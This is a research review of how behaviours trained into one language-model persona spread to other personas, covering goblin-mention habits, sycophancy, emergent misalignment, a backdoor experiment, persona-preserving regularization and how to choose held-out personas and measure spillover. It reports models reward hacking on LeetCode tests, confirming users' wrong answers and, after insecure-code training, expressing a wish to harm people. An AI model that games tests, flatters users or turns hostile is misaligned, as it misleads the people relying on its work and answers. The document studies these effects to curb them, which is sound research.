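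The goblin results fit the theory less well. Alignment removed 94% of the Playful Mentor's distance from the default, but narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, compared with 16.6 for "You are a helpful assistant" in Qwen3-4B. Something other than distance must have limited the spread of goblins from the Playful Mentor to other personas. The training data may be part of the reason, though the experiment does not isolate its effect. The researchers generated the goblin answers under the Playful Mentor's sentence, with an added instruction to include a goblin, so the answers suited that character from the start. A helpful assistant trained on them had to learn a nerdy voice as well as the goblins.

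Results from other interventions are consistent with the hierarchy. Training the default persona first made what the model later learned under other prompts spread further, and the penalty that kept the default persona from changing also kept goblins from spreading.

### Where the behaviour sits in the model

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the shared and the local parts inside the model. In a chat model's input, the system prompt comes near the start, followed by the user's question and then the assistant header, a few tokens that mark the beginning of the model's turn. The system prompt varies from persona to persona, but the assistant header does not.

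The researchers used activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model on a question but replaced its activations at some positions in one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning, given the same input. If the goblins disappeared from its answer, the habit depended on what fine-tuning had changed at those positions.

In models with a narrow goblin habit, patching the positions around the system prompt reduced the goblins substantially, while patching the assistant header did little. The reverse was true of the helpful-assistant model, whose goblins spread widely. For reward hacking, the assistant header mattered more than the system prompt in most models, but the narrower the behaviour, the more the system prompt mattered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the default persona exerts its influence through the assistant header, and local personas through the system prompt positions.

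Part of this follows from the definition of narrowness, because a habit that appears under only one system prompt must depend on that prompt somehow. Training could have changed only how the model responds to the prompt at the assistant header, but the patching results suggest that in the narrow goblin models it changed how the model processes the prompt itself. The results don't show that what is at the assistant header is a persona. It could be any habit of answering that the model uses regardless of the prompt.

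Which layers the training changes may matter as well, although the evidence comes from spread across topics. Mukherjee and colleagues compared training only the first three layers of a model with training only the last three. They converted each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the rates of unsafe advice on two topics follow a line:

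*z*(other topic) = α + β · *z*(trained topic)

For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 with the first layers and 0.37 with the last. As a hypothetical example, suppose the unsafe rate on medicine rises from 50% to 84% and the rate on home repairs starts at 16%. The home-repair rate would then reach about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

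Common ways of restraining fine-tuning had less effect. In one model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined closely, varying the size of the low-rank adapters or the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Unlike unsafe advice, sycophancy spread to other topics about as strongly whichever layers the researchers trained. Researchers have yet to test whether training the last layers would also confine a habit to one persona.

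### The Assistant in other roles

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that question. This accounts for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a language model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than others to be malicious, so the examples are evidence of a malicious Assistant. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

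This predicts which traits will change together more readily than which personas will be affected. The effect on the merchant depends on whether the language model treats the merchant as the Assistant playing a part or as a separate person. If the merchant is the Assistant playing a part, whatever the model learned about the Assistant in training should apply to the merchant too.

Marks and colleagues describe something like this, which they call "persona leakage", where the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, or perhaps in every persona it adopts. In their example, a user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads, and to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and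 "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the pre-trained version usually gave the two outcomes about even odds.

The setup is close to a bystander test, because post-training had concentrated on the Assistant's side of conversations but its effects appeared in the user's words. Marks and colleagues consider leakage as one explanation. They also consider that the language model might have acquired preferences of its own, or learned to expect stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

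Evidence from models' internal activations favours the idea that a persona is the Assistant in costume, at least for characters that a prompt asks the model to play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. It found that features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active when the model role-played, but not when it wrote about characters in a story. Strengthening or weakening some of these features changed the role-played personas but not the story characters. The personas grew more distinct from each other in deeper layers.

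This agrees with the Persona Hierarchy Model, though the experiment didn't involve fine-tuning one persona and then testing others. It suggests that training the Assistant should affect a merchant in a system prompt more than a merchant in a novel.

Personas can also share something other than a character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of tasks, recorded which task they chose, and gave each task a score for how much the model preferred it. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these scores from the model's activations. They trained it only on the Assistant but also applied it to other personas.

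An evil persona provided the hardest test because its preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The probe's predictions still correlated weakly but positively with the evil persona's own preferences (0.24), whereas a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have failed. The probe seems to have found a part of the model that represents a preference for a task, whichever character the model is playing. When Gilg and colleagues added this signal to one task and subtracted it from the other, they could change how often the model chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six personas.

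In open-ended conversations, the same intervention made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the Assistant was. If fine-tuning alters a mechanism like this one, a bystander may change in a way that does not resemble the target behaviour. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a single set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear evidence of one.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to a training test. Qwen2.5-32B has a default system prompt that begins "You are Qwen". The researchers fine-tuned the model with and without this sentence on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Removing it reduced misalignment on all three, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

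This would be expected if the sentence brings out the default persona and so exposes it to the training. But if the sentence was restored for testing, the training and test prompts no longer matched, which could also have reduced the misalignment. The researchers' own explanation is that emergent misalignment requires a coherent, well-behaved character to destabilise.

### Characters that resemble each other

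The experiments in *Story Imprinting* suggest that a persona picks up habits from the characters it most resembles, whereas every explanation so far has centred on the default persona.

The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories for each run. In half of them a helpful, polite character had one odd habit, and in the other half a rival had a different one. Both habits had the same trigger, as in the stories about bees and crows. The researchers then swapped the habits between the characters and trained again, in case one habit was easier to learn than the other.

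The assistant took on the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the dismissive character was replaced by a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it, the assistant took on the helpful character's habit in about 30% of conversations and the polite person's in about 20%. The researchers call this the affinity effect.

When a system prompt made the model sarcastic or secretly harmful, the model also favoured the matching rival's habit, just as it had with the crows under the dismissive persona. The model already had both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared.

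In another experiment, the rival was sarcastic, ended his replies in French and answered in lists. System prompts gave the model progressively more of these features. As the persona became more like the rival, it mostly showed more of his habit and less of the ordinary helper's. This is the most direct evidence here that a learned behaviour spreads to similar personas, because only the similarity changed and the weights stayed the same.

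Similarity can be hard to guess in advance. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the name of a university and filled it in only at the end, so that characters from elite and non-elite universities were otherwise alike. The university appeared on cups and clothing and had no role in the plot. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 showed the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%, although OpenAI presumably hadn't trained the assistant to think of itself as a graduate of an elite university.

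The researchers explain the effect through the model's internal state at the moment of the trigger. The more this state in an ordinary chat resembles the one that precedes talk of bees in the stories, the more likely the model is to talk about bees. On this view, the resemblance depends on how the model represents the situation, including how the character has behaved up to that point. Whether the character is human seems to matter less. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people did.

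They see a possible conflict with the persona selection model because the assistant picked up the habit of talking about bees. A story about a helpful woman who talks about bees is no evidence about what the Assistant is like, and it's hard to think of a familiar type of person whose habits include both.

The spread of habits from story characters to the Assistant is also in tension with *Many Are My Names*, in which story characters lacked the Assistant's features. Both findings can hold if similar conduct, such as being polite and giving advice, is enough to carry a habit across without any shared identity.

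*Story Imprinting* is limited evidence about bystanders. The model learned the habits from characters in stories, and no persona was trained to show them under its own system prompt. The researchers also could not fully control how the characters differed. A dismissive character may differ from a helpful one in tone and place in the story as well as helpfulness, and any of these differences could affect the outcome.

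### Distance from the default and distance from the bystander

Under these theories, the distance between the trained persona and the default should predict how widely a behaviour spreads, and each bystander's distance from the trained persona should predict whether that bystander acquires it.

The two can differ, as the role map by Lu and colleagues illustrates. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each role's answers, rather than taking them at the last token of the input, and looked for the directions along which the roles varied most. The main direction had consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default persona lay 0.03 from the consultants' end. They also define a closely related direction, the Assistant Axis, as the default persona's average activations minus the average of the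 other roles.

Likeness to the Assistant is the largest single difference between personas, but not the only one. Capturing 70% of the variation among roles took between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model. In two of the three models, the second direction separated swarms and hives from teenagers and amateurs, so a hive and a teenager could be equally far from the Assistant and still very far from each other. If someone trained the hive to mention goblins, its distance from the Assistant would give a single forecast for all the bystanders together, while its distance from each bystander would suggest that the swarm is more likely than the teenager to start mentioning goblins too.

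Lu and colleagues did not test this forecast. They pushed models along the Assistant Axis as the models answered, and found that pushing them away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on other identities. This shows that the axis affects which character a model plays, but not which other personas would pick up a newly trained habit.

Zhao and colleagues tested how widely behaviours spread, but narrowness averages over all the bystanders, so it cannot show whether some changed more than others. For instance, it cannot show whether the goblins turned up more often under the angel prompt than under the merchant prompt after they aligned the Playful Mentor with the angel. Their grid has a separate cell for each pair of trained and test prompts, so the same data could show where behaviours spread, but the correlations they report use only the distance from the default.

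*Story Imprinting* tested which personas pick up habits, but it varied similarity by rewriting the prompt and did not measure similarity in the activations. None of these studies measures the distance between a trained persona and each bystander and then checks whether the nearer bystanders changed more.

Such a test would have to train personas other than the default. If the default is the trained persona, a bystander's distance from the trained persona is also its distance from the default, so the test could not show which distance matters. The test would also need a behaviour that spreads. Goblins trained under prompts other than the default hardly appeared elsewhere, so there would be almost no differences between bystanders to rank. Sycophancy spread much further in the matching runs, so bystanders could differ more.

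## Which personas should be held out?

The average bystander rate depends on which bystanders a researcher chooses. Suppose a goblin habit appears in 60% of answers under personas that resemble the trained one and in 10% under personas that don't. Testing the model on nine similar personas and three dissimilar ones gives an average of 47.5%, while testing the same model on three similar and nine dissimilar ones gives 22.5%.

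Zhao and colleagues list the prompts behind their averages. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when prompted as a helpful assistant, and it then mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under 17 other prompts. (The number of prompts may be 18. The count of 17 leaves out the angel, which has no tick in the goblin column of their list.) Thirteen of the 17 describe a character, such as a merchant, a noir detective or an amnesiac. The other four are an empty prompt, "You are a tool-using AI assistant", an instruction not to talk about goblins and a string of random tokens.

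### What each kind of prompt tests

| Kind of test prompt | Example | What a high rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | (empty) | The habit reaches users who never choose a persona |
| Generic assistant | "You are a tool-using AI assistant" | The habit belongs to the ordinary assistant, however the prompt describes it |
| Persona close to the trained one | A shopkeeper, after training the merchant | The habit spreads at least to similar characters |
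| Distant persona | The Echo, a consciousness left over from extinct societies | The habit reaches characters that share little with the trained one |
| Opposite persona | A solemn clerk, after training a playful mentor | The habit survives in a character it doesn't suit |
| Instruction without a persona | "Keep your reasoning short and concise" | The habit appears without any description of a character |
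| Random tokens | A string of unrelated word fragments | The habit does not need a meaningful prompt |
| Rewording of the trained persona | "Act as a supportive AI helper" | The habit does not depend on the exact words (this is not a bystander) |

*The shopkeeper, the clerk and the reworded assistant are invented examples. The others come from Zhao and colleagues.*

An empty system prompt gives different models different input. Qwen3-4B receives no system text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives a header with a date, and Qwen2.5-32B receives a sentence identifying it as Qwen. A researcher who compares "no system prompt" across models should therefore check the full text each model receives.

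The random string helps to interpret a low rate under another prompt. If the goblins disappear under both the merchant prompt and the random tokens, any unfamiliar text may be enough to stop the habit, so the merchant's low rate is weak evidence about the merchant persona. If they disappear under the merchant prompt but not the random tokens, the description of the merchant is a more likely cause.

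Some personas also leave less room for the behaviour. The noir detective in the goblin test "speaks in terse, cynical observations", and a short answer has fewer places to mention a goblin than a long one. One terse persona does little harm in a list of 17, but a list made up mostly of terse personas would make almost any verbal habit seem confined to the trained persona. The homunculus comes from alchemy, so it may leave more room for goblins.

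### Close personas and opposites

A set of bystanders with no personas close to the trained one can miss a behaviour that spreads only a short way. Very different personas are also useful, because a behaviour that reaches them has clearly spread.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards the models showed no emergent misalignment without a system prompt or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but the misalignment returned with "You are evil". Similarly, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4.1 model that gave no misaligned answers in the standard test but was substantially misaligned under a coding prompt.

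"You are evil" is weak evidence by itself, because it is practically a request for bad behaviour and an untrained model might comply too. *Inoculation Prompting* reports a more surprising result: "You write secure code" also brought out the misalignment to some degree. A human reader would see this prompt as the opposite of writing insecure code, but it may have been a close match for the model because both the prompt and the training examples are about writing code.

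Two personas with opposite meanings can therefore be close together in the model's activations. Researchers who want a persona far from the trained one should measure the distance with the average activations described in the previous section, rather than judge it by how different the two descriptions sound.

### Prompts that ask for the behaviour or forbid it

When Zhao and colleagues calculate narrowness, they leave out test prompts that explicitly request the target behaviour. One of their prompts tells the model to write code that passes the given test case but fails on most other inputs. A model that reward hacks under this prompt may be following instructions, so its rate there doesn't show that reward hacking has spread. The same prompt isn't excluded when the target behaviour is goblins, because it doesn't request them.

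Requests are still useful for testing separately whether a suppressed behaviour remains easy to bring out. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a weak version of the safeguard discussed below kept reward hacking at or below 0.7% under the ordinary prompts, but the rate was 7.6% under a prompt that explained the loophole and encouraged the model to use it.

There is no matching exclusion for prompts that forbid the behaviour. The goblin test includes the order not to talk about goblins, which Zhao and colleagues call "Anti_creature". If the model obeys, this prompt lowers the average and makes the habit look narrower than it is. The largest possible effect is easy to work out. If the rate under Anti_creature was zero, the other 16 prompts must have averaged

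39.4 × 17 / 16 ≈ 41.9%

and narrowness would fall from 16.6 points to 14.1. That is a small change, but in a set of four prompts an obedient model's zero would pull the average down by a quarter.

A prohibition doesn't always lower the average, however. In the LeetCode experiment, the model cheated more often when told not to than without a system prompt. This is a good reason to test such prompts and to report them separately. They show whether an instruction can suppress the behaviour, whereas the merchant shows whether the behaviour has spread to a character with no instruction about it.

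### A bystander whose voice is in the training data

The Playful Mentor is among the 17 test prompts, but it is not a neutral bystander, because every training example had its writing style. Qwen3-4B wrote the goblin answers as the Playful Mentor, and Zhao and colleagues then paired them with "You are a helpful assistant" instead of the Playful Mentor's prompt.

The trained model will probably respond to the Playful Mentor prompt in the same nerdy voice, which always came with goblins in its training. A high goblin rate under this prompt could therefore come from the voice, even if nothing passed from the helpful assistant to other characters. Another test prompt, which gives the AI a "vivid inner life" and calls it "wise, playful, curious", may have the same problem, but milder.

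Even if the Playful Mentor mentioned goblins in every answer, the other 16 prompts would have averaged 35.6%, so that persona cannot explain the wide spread. But in a study with only three or four bystanders, one such persona could produce most of the apparent spillover. Researchers can avoid this by generating the answers without a persona, or by excluding the persona that wrote them from the average.

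### Rewordings

Rewordings of the trained persona are not bystanders, but they help interpret the bystanders' rates. Suppose a model learns to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" but doesn't mention them under "Act as a supportive AI helper". The habit depends on the wording of the prompt, so its absence under the counselor prompt is weak evidence about whether it can spread from one persona to another.

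Wording can matter a lot. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models short persona descriptions that differed in one attribute, such as a higher or lower tolerance for risk. They measured how far each attribute moved the model's preference between two answers, and how much that effect grew or shrank with further training. They then changed the prompt and checked whether the pattern still predicted answers to new questions.

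Zhou and colleagues found that after a rewording, a newly estimated pattern predicted the answers better than the old one in all six pairs of models tested, even when the old pattern's overall strength was adjusted. When they changed only the examples in the prompt, the old pattern often remained useful. They did not train habits into a persona and look for them elsewhere, so the result applies only loosely to goblins. Still, a researcher who tests one wording per persona cannot separate the effect of the character from the effect of the wording.

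### How a persona stops being held out

A persona can affect training even when it is absent from the examples that teach a behaviour. Most obviously, it can appear in contrasting examples, as the default persona does when it gives ordinary answers in the goblin experiment.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, show how to divide the test prompts after such training. They taught models a desired trait, such as answering in French, from data in which most answers also had an undesired trait, such as writing in capitals. They prefixed those answers with an instruction to show the undesired trait. The few answers without that trait had four kinds of prompts: neutral prompts, unrelated text that wasn't an instruction, prompts opposed in meaning to the trait, and direct orders not to show it.

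The researchers tested with new prompts of these four kinds and with prompts of kinds they had left out of the training. In both groups, the undesired trait was rarer than with ordinary fine-tuning or with putting the request in front of every answer. The results on the left-out kinds are the stronger evidence. In the goblin experiment, if the counselor had supplied contrasting examples, a therapist would be a new persona of a familiar kind, while a pirate would be of a new kind.

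Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that under the standard helpful-assistant prompt, the undesired trait was about as rare as in a model trained only on clean answers. But on average across all the prompts that didn't request the trait, it was more common than in the clean model. A researcher who tested only the assistant prompt would have missed this difference.

In *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, Luz de Araujo (2025) makes a similar case for language systems in general. He proposes testing a system on measurable requirements that its training did not include, because it can get worse on these while improving on the ones it was trained to meet. The same reasoning supports holding out whole categories of personas, as well as individual names.

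A bystander can also stop being a held-out control in a less visible way, when researchers use its answers to choose training settings. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings, asks the counselor 100 questions after each and keeps the model whose answers mention goblins least often. If the true rate is 5% under every setting, the lowest of the ten measured rates will still average about 2% by chance alone. That rate is biased even though the counselor was in none of the training examples, because the researcher used the counselor's answers to choose the model. A fair estimate needs new questions, and a claim about other characters needs new personas too.

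Tuning the training settings can also reduce spillover by making the training less effective. Mukherjee and colleagues, who studied spread across topics, found that when changes to the learning rate, weight decay and length of training reduced unsafe answers on other topics, they mostly weakened the behaviour on the trained topic too. A researcher who tunes these settings to lower the bystander rate should therefore also check the matched rate.

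Their work also shows why a separate final test is useful. When they used data from all five models to fit lines relating unsafe advice on one topic to unsafe advice on another, R² was at least 0.9 for every pair of topics (1 is a perfect fit). When they predicted each model from lines fitted to the other four, the median R² for unsafe advice fell to 0.67.

An earlier stage of training can make a persona unusable as a bystander before an experiment begins. Zhao and colleagues trained models on goblins with no system prompt, then again under another prompt, and compared them with models that had only one of the two stages.

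| Goblin training | Rate under the second-stage prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

*Goblin rates from Zhao and colleagues, averaged over three second-stage prompts.*

The rate was already 46.4% before the second stage and rose to 68.0% after it. Without the earlier measurement, someone who knew only about the second stage might attribute the whole 68.0% to it. The second stage added 21.6 points here but produced a rate of only 0.4% without the earlier training, so the earlier training had also changed how the model responded to the second stage.

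The first stage can reduce the narrowness of the second even when the two teach different behaviours. After a first stage on goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy trained under other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Researchers can therefore be sure that a bystander was held out only from the training they know about. Outsiders who fine-tune a commercial model can usually say only that a persona was absent from their own fine-tuning.

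### Persona-preserving regularization

A regularizer is a term that researchers add to the training objective to discourage unwanted changes. The penalty introduced earlier is one, which Zhao and colleagues call persona-preserving regularization. It limited the spread of goblins by keeping the default persona's answers close to the original model's.

The rest of the objective trains the goblin behavior under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so the model must learn to respond differently to that prompt than to an empty one to do well on both parts.

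| Model and behaviour | Matched rate, without → with penalty | Average under other prompts, without → with penalty | Highest possible average with penalty, excluding the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% → 61.0% | 39.4% → 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% → 64.0% | 50.5% → 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% → 74.2% | 69.5% → 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% → 86.7% | 87.1% → 24.5% | 26.1% |

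*Results of supervised fine-tuning from Zhao and colleagues. The last column is a calculation from their averages, with 17 test prompts for goblins and 16 for reward hacking.*

The last column is included because the default (empty) prompt has two roles. The penalty protects it directly, and Zhao and colleagues also count it among the "other" prompts, as a prefix the model has not seen in training. That is fair for the model trained without the penalty. For the model trained with it, a low goblin rate under the empty prompt shows that the regularizer worked as designed. Only the remaining prompts test whether the protection spread.

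If *n* prompts have an average rate *r* and the protected one has a rate of zero, the others average *r* × *n* / (*n* − 1). For goblins in Qwen3-4B, leaving out the protected prompt raises the average only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For the model without the penalty, the default's goblin rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the other 16 prompts averaged at least 35.6%. Even in the least favourable case, the penalty lowered their average by about 31 points, so the protection did extend to personas that were not penalised.

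The same overlap matters more in a small set. In the backdoor experiment, the default was one of only five prompts without the trigger. With the penalty, the averages over those prompts were 2.1% to 4.6%. Leaving out the default could raise them by as much as a quarter, to a range of 2.6% to 5.8%, which would not change the conclusion.

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order in which the penalty compares the original model with the new one, which makes it harsher on answers the original model would rarely give. Suppose that the original model would mention a goblin with a probability of 1% and the new one does so with a probability of 50%. With only these two outcomes, mentioning a goblin or not, the version for supervised fine-tuning gives a penalty of

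0.01 ln(0.01/0.50) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.50) ≈ 0.64

and the reversed version gives

0.50 ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.99) ≈ 1.61.

A newly discovered exploit is this kind of answer. On the LeetCode problems, the penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking under all four prompts. Accuracy under the programmer prompt was 44.2%, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after training without a penalty. A standard penalty, which discourages changes under the training prompt, also stopped reward hacking but left accuracy at 40.7%.

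These four prompts are a weak test of how far the protection reached. The paper describes every prompt except the trained one as held out, but the penalty uses the default prompt, so only two remain. These are the helpful assistant, which is very close to the default, and the prompt that forbids reward hacking. Neither is a character far from the default. The model had also stopped cheating under the programmer prompt, so there was little cheating left to spread.

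The researchers also tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 and measured the results under the evaluation prompts. If they used these results to choose the weight of 0.05, they selected the model with the same prompts they used to test it. This would hardly affect the reward hacking result, because the rate was near zero at every weight under every prompt except the one that encouraged hacking. Accuracy did depend on the weight, so choosing the weight this way could have made the accuracy result look slightly better.

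### Sampling from a larger population

Zhao and colleagues used thirteen characters, a small sample of what a system prompt can describe, and don't claim to have drawn them at random. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) used a larger sample to study how personas change the answers of seven language models. The personas came from an existing set of 162 in 12 categories, including occupations, religions and political figures. Every prompt put the persona after "You are a", so the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

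They compared these personas with no persona at all and with a control group of 30: "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4. The paraphrases show how much answers vary because of wording alone. In every model and on every dataset, answers varied more across the ordinary personas than across the paraphrases. On a test of common misconceptions, the gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst personas was 38.56 percentage points.

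Luz de Araujo and Roth's control group would work well in a bystander test, although they did not fine-tune the models. A researcher could ask the trained model the same questions under 30 rewordings of its trained persona. If the goblin rates under these rewordings range from 45% to 65%, a counselor persona with a rate of 50% has behaved no differently from a reworded assistant. The paraphrases need checking, though, because GPT-4's list includes "dependable underling" and "serviceable secretary", which are almost separate characters.

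The 162 personas would also need some work before they could serve as bystanders. Fifty are professions and another 17 are people in particular industries, while only three describe social class, so an average that counts every persona equally would give occupation far more weight than social class. Some entries are near-duplicates, such as "doctor" and "physician", and one, "basketball boxer", appears to be a mistake.

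Near-duplicate personas can still behave differently. Gemma-7b-inst refused an average of 28.73% of requests across the datasets as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african american person". GPT-4 refused 22.82% of questions about attitudes as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider. A persona that refuses nearly everything will rarely mention goblins, so its low rate would not show how far the habit of mentioning them had spread.

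The 275 roles of Lu and colleagues are a better source for sampling by distance, since they range from roles close to the default, such as the generalist and the interpreter, to distant ones. But their order by distance depends on the model. The five roles least similar to the default include the procrastinator, the hoarder and the zealot in Llama 3.3 70B, and the poet, the pirate and the leviathan in Qwen 3 32B. The two sets of five have no role in common. Researchers therefore need to measure distances in the model they are about to train.

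### A procedure for choosing bystanders

The following procedure combines practices from these studies, none of which uses all of it. Nobody has tested whether it gives better estimates than a simpler choice of personas.

1. **Define the population.** Researchers should say which personas their claim covers, for example the personalities a chat product offers or any occupation a system prompt can name. From this list they remove the trained persona, its rewordings, the persona that wrote the training answers, and any persona used in contrasting examples or in a regularizer.

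2. **Check that the model can play them.** With the original model and a separate set of questions, they drop personas that it mostly refuses or ignores. Lu and colleagues kept only roles with at least ten answers that were suitably in character.

3. **Sample by distance band.** They measure each persona's distance from the trained persona, sort the list into near, middle and far bands, and draw the same number at random from each. They also record the distance from the default, since the two can differ. For a trained counselor in Qwen 3 32B, caregivers and healers are plausible members of the near band, and smugglers and spies of the far one. An average over equal bands overrepresents the smaller ones, so the results should also appear band by band.

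4. **Split the sample into development and final sets.** The development set is for choosing settings and stopping points. Near-duplicates such as the doctor and the physician go on the same side, because a final test on physicians is not new if doctors helped to choose the model. It also helps to reserve a whole category for the final set. How many personas each set needs depends on the precision the researchers want, which a later section covers.

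5. **Fix the list before training.** The researchers write down the exact prompts, the questions, the scoring rule and the prompts that count towards the average. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they froze a questionnaire template before running two of their models and reused it for the later ones.

6. **Use the final set once.** If its results lead the researchers to change the training, those personas join the development set and the next version needs a fresh draw.

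The empty prompt, the generic assistant, the random string and any prompts that request or forbid the behaviour stay outside the bands. Researchers choose them for a particular purpose, so each should have its own line in the results.

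## How is the amount of spillover calculated?

Zhao and colleagues measure spillover by narrowness, the matched rate minus the average bystander rate. Narrowness is easy to calculate because it requires testing only the fine-tuned model, but very different outcomes can produce the same value. Researchers can remove most of this ambiguity by also testing the original model and calculating how much each persona's rate changed.

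### What narrowness leaves out

Let *B*(*b*; *t*) be the share of answers that show the target behaviour when researchers train a model under persona *t* and test it under persona *b*. With *n* bystanders,

narrowness(*t*) = *B*(*t*; *t*) − (1/*n*) Σ *B*(*b*; *t*)

where the sum runs over the bystanders. Suppose the merchant is the trained persona and mentions goblins in 60% of answers, while three bystanders mention them in 20%, 30% and 40%. The bystanders' average is 30%, so narrowness is 30 points.

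The formula doesn't include the model's behavior before training, so narrowness is 30 points whether or not the habit has spread. It has spread to all three bystanders if they never mentioned goblins before training, but to none of them if they already did so in 20%, 30% and 40% of answers.

Narrowness also depends on how well the model learned the behaviour. After weak training, the matched rate might be 10% and the bystander rate 8%, a narrowness of 2 points. After stronger training, the rates might be 90% and 70%, a narrowness of 20 points. Narrowness is ten times as large in the second case, but if every baseline was zero, the behaviour spread about equally well in both, because the bystander rate was 0.80 of the matched rate after the weak training and 0.78 after the stronger training. This could affect the correlation between persona distance and narrowness. If a behaviour is easier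 to learn under some prompts than others, models trained under those prompts will tend to have higher narrowness for that reason alone.

Narrowness is zero both for a model that learned nothing and for one whose new behaviour spread fully to every other prompt. In the LeetCode experiment on reward hacking, the model trained without a penalty cheated about half the time under the programmer prompt and the others alike, so its narrowness was −0.2 points. The model trained with the standard penalty never cheated, so its narrowness was zero. These values alone don't show which model cheats. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the measure so that a small value is a sign of broad spread only if the behaviour remains strong under both the trained prompt and the others.

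The average also hides which bystanders changed. Suppose the merchant's matched rate is 60% again and there are four bystanders. All four might mention goblins in 30% of answers, or a shopkeeper and an auctioneer might mention them in 60% while a monk and a ghost never do. Narrowness is 30 points in both cases, but in the second the habit has spread fully to the characters most like the merchant and not at all to the rest. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the researchers report a separate rate for each bystander.

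### Dividing one change by another

To correct for the baselines, researchers first calculate how much each persona changed:

change(*p*) = rate under *p* after training − rate under *p* before training

They can then divide a bystander's change by the trained persona's change:

spillover ratio(*b*) = change(*b*) / change(*t*)

Suppose that before training, a model confirms users' wrong answers 40% of the time under both the trained persona and a bystander. After training, the rates are 67% and 46%. The rate rose by 27 points under the trained persona and by 6 under the bystander, so the ratio is 6/27, or 0.22. Dividing the raw rates would give 46/67, or 0.69, because it counts the original 40% as an effect of training.

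The final rates in this example come from the sycophancy runs described earlier, rounded to whole numbers. Zhao and colleagues don't give the untrained model's rates alongside them, and the ratio depends heavily on those missing rates. If the untrained model never confirmed wrong answers, the ratio is 0.69. If it confirmed 20% of them under every prompt, the ratio is 0.55, and at 40% it is about 0.2. Without the untrained model's rates, it isn't clear whether the sycophancy spread widely or hardly at all.

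A ratio of 0 means that the bystander did not change, and a ratio of 1 means that it changed as much as the trained persona. The ratio is negative if the bystander moved in the opposite direction, and above 1 if it changed more than the trained persona.

*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), which shares its main title with the paper on insecure code in the previous section, provides a precedent for this calculation. They studied how training under a special instruction changes a model's behaviour once the instruction is removed. Their factor *k* is the change in a trait without the instruction divided by the change with it.

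To estimate *k*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, under a prompt that asked for only one of them. They rated eight traits from 0 to 100, before and after training, with and without the request. Four such experiments gave 32 pairs of changes. The ratio of the two changes was consistently close to 1 and fell slightly when the changes were large, so the request did little to confine what the model learned to prompts that contained it. But the two prompts differed by a single word ("Write a playful response" and "Write a response"), so the result doesn't show what the ratio would be for characters as different as a merchant and a ghost.

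If the ratio is roughly constant, the amount that spreads is the ratio multiplied by the amount the model learned under the trained persona. Suppose training makes any persona mention goblins in 60% of answers, and a journalist persona that starts at zero always changes half as much as the trained persona. Training a merchant who starts at zero adds 60 points, so the journalist gains 30. Training a storyteller who already mentions goblins in half of all answers adds only 10 points, so the journalist gains 5. Narrowness is 30 points for the merchant and 55 for the storyteller, even though the ratio is the same. Wichers and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why inoculation prompting can work. A prompt that already brings out the bad behaviour leaves the model little to learn, so little spreads.

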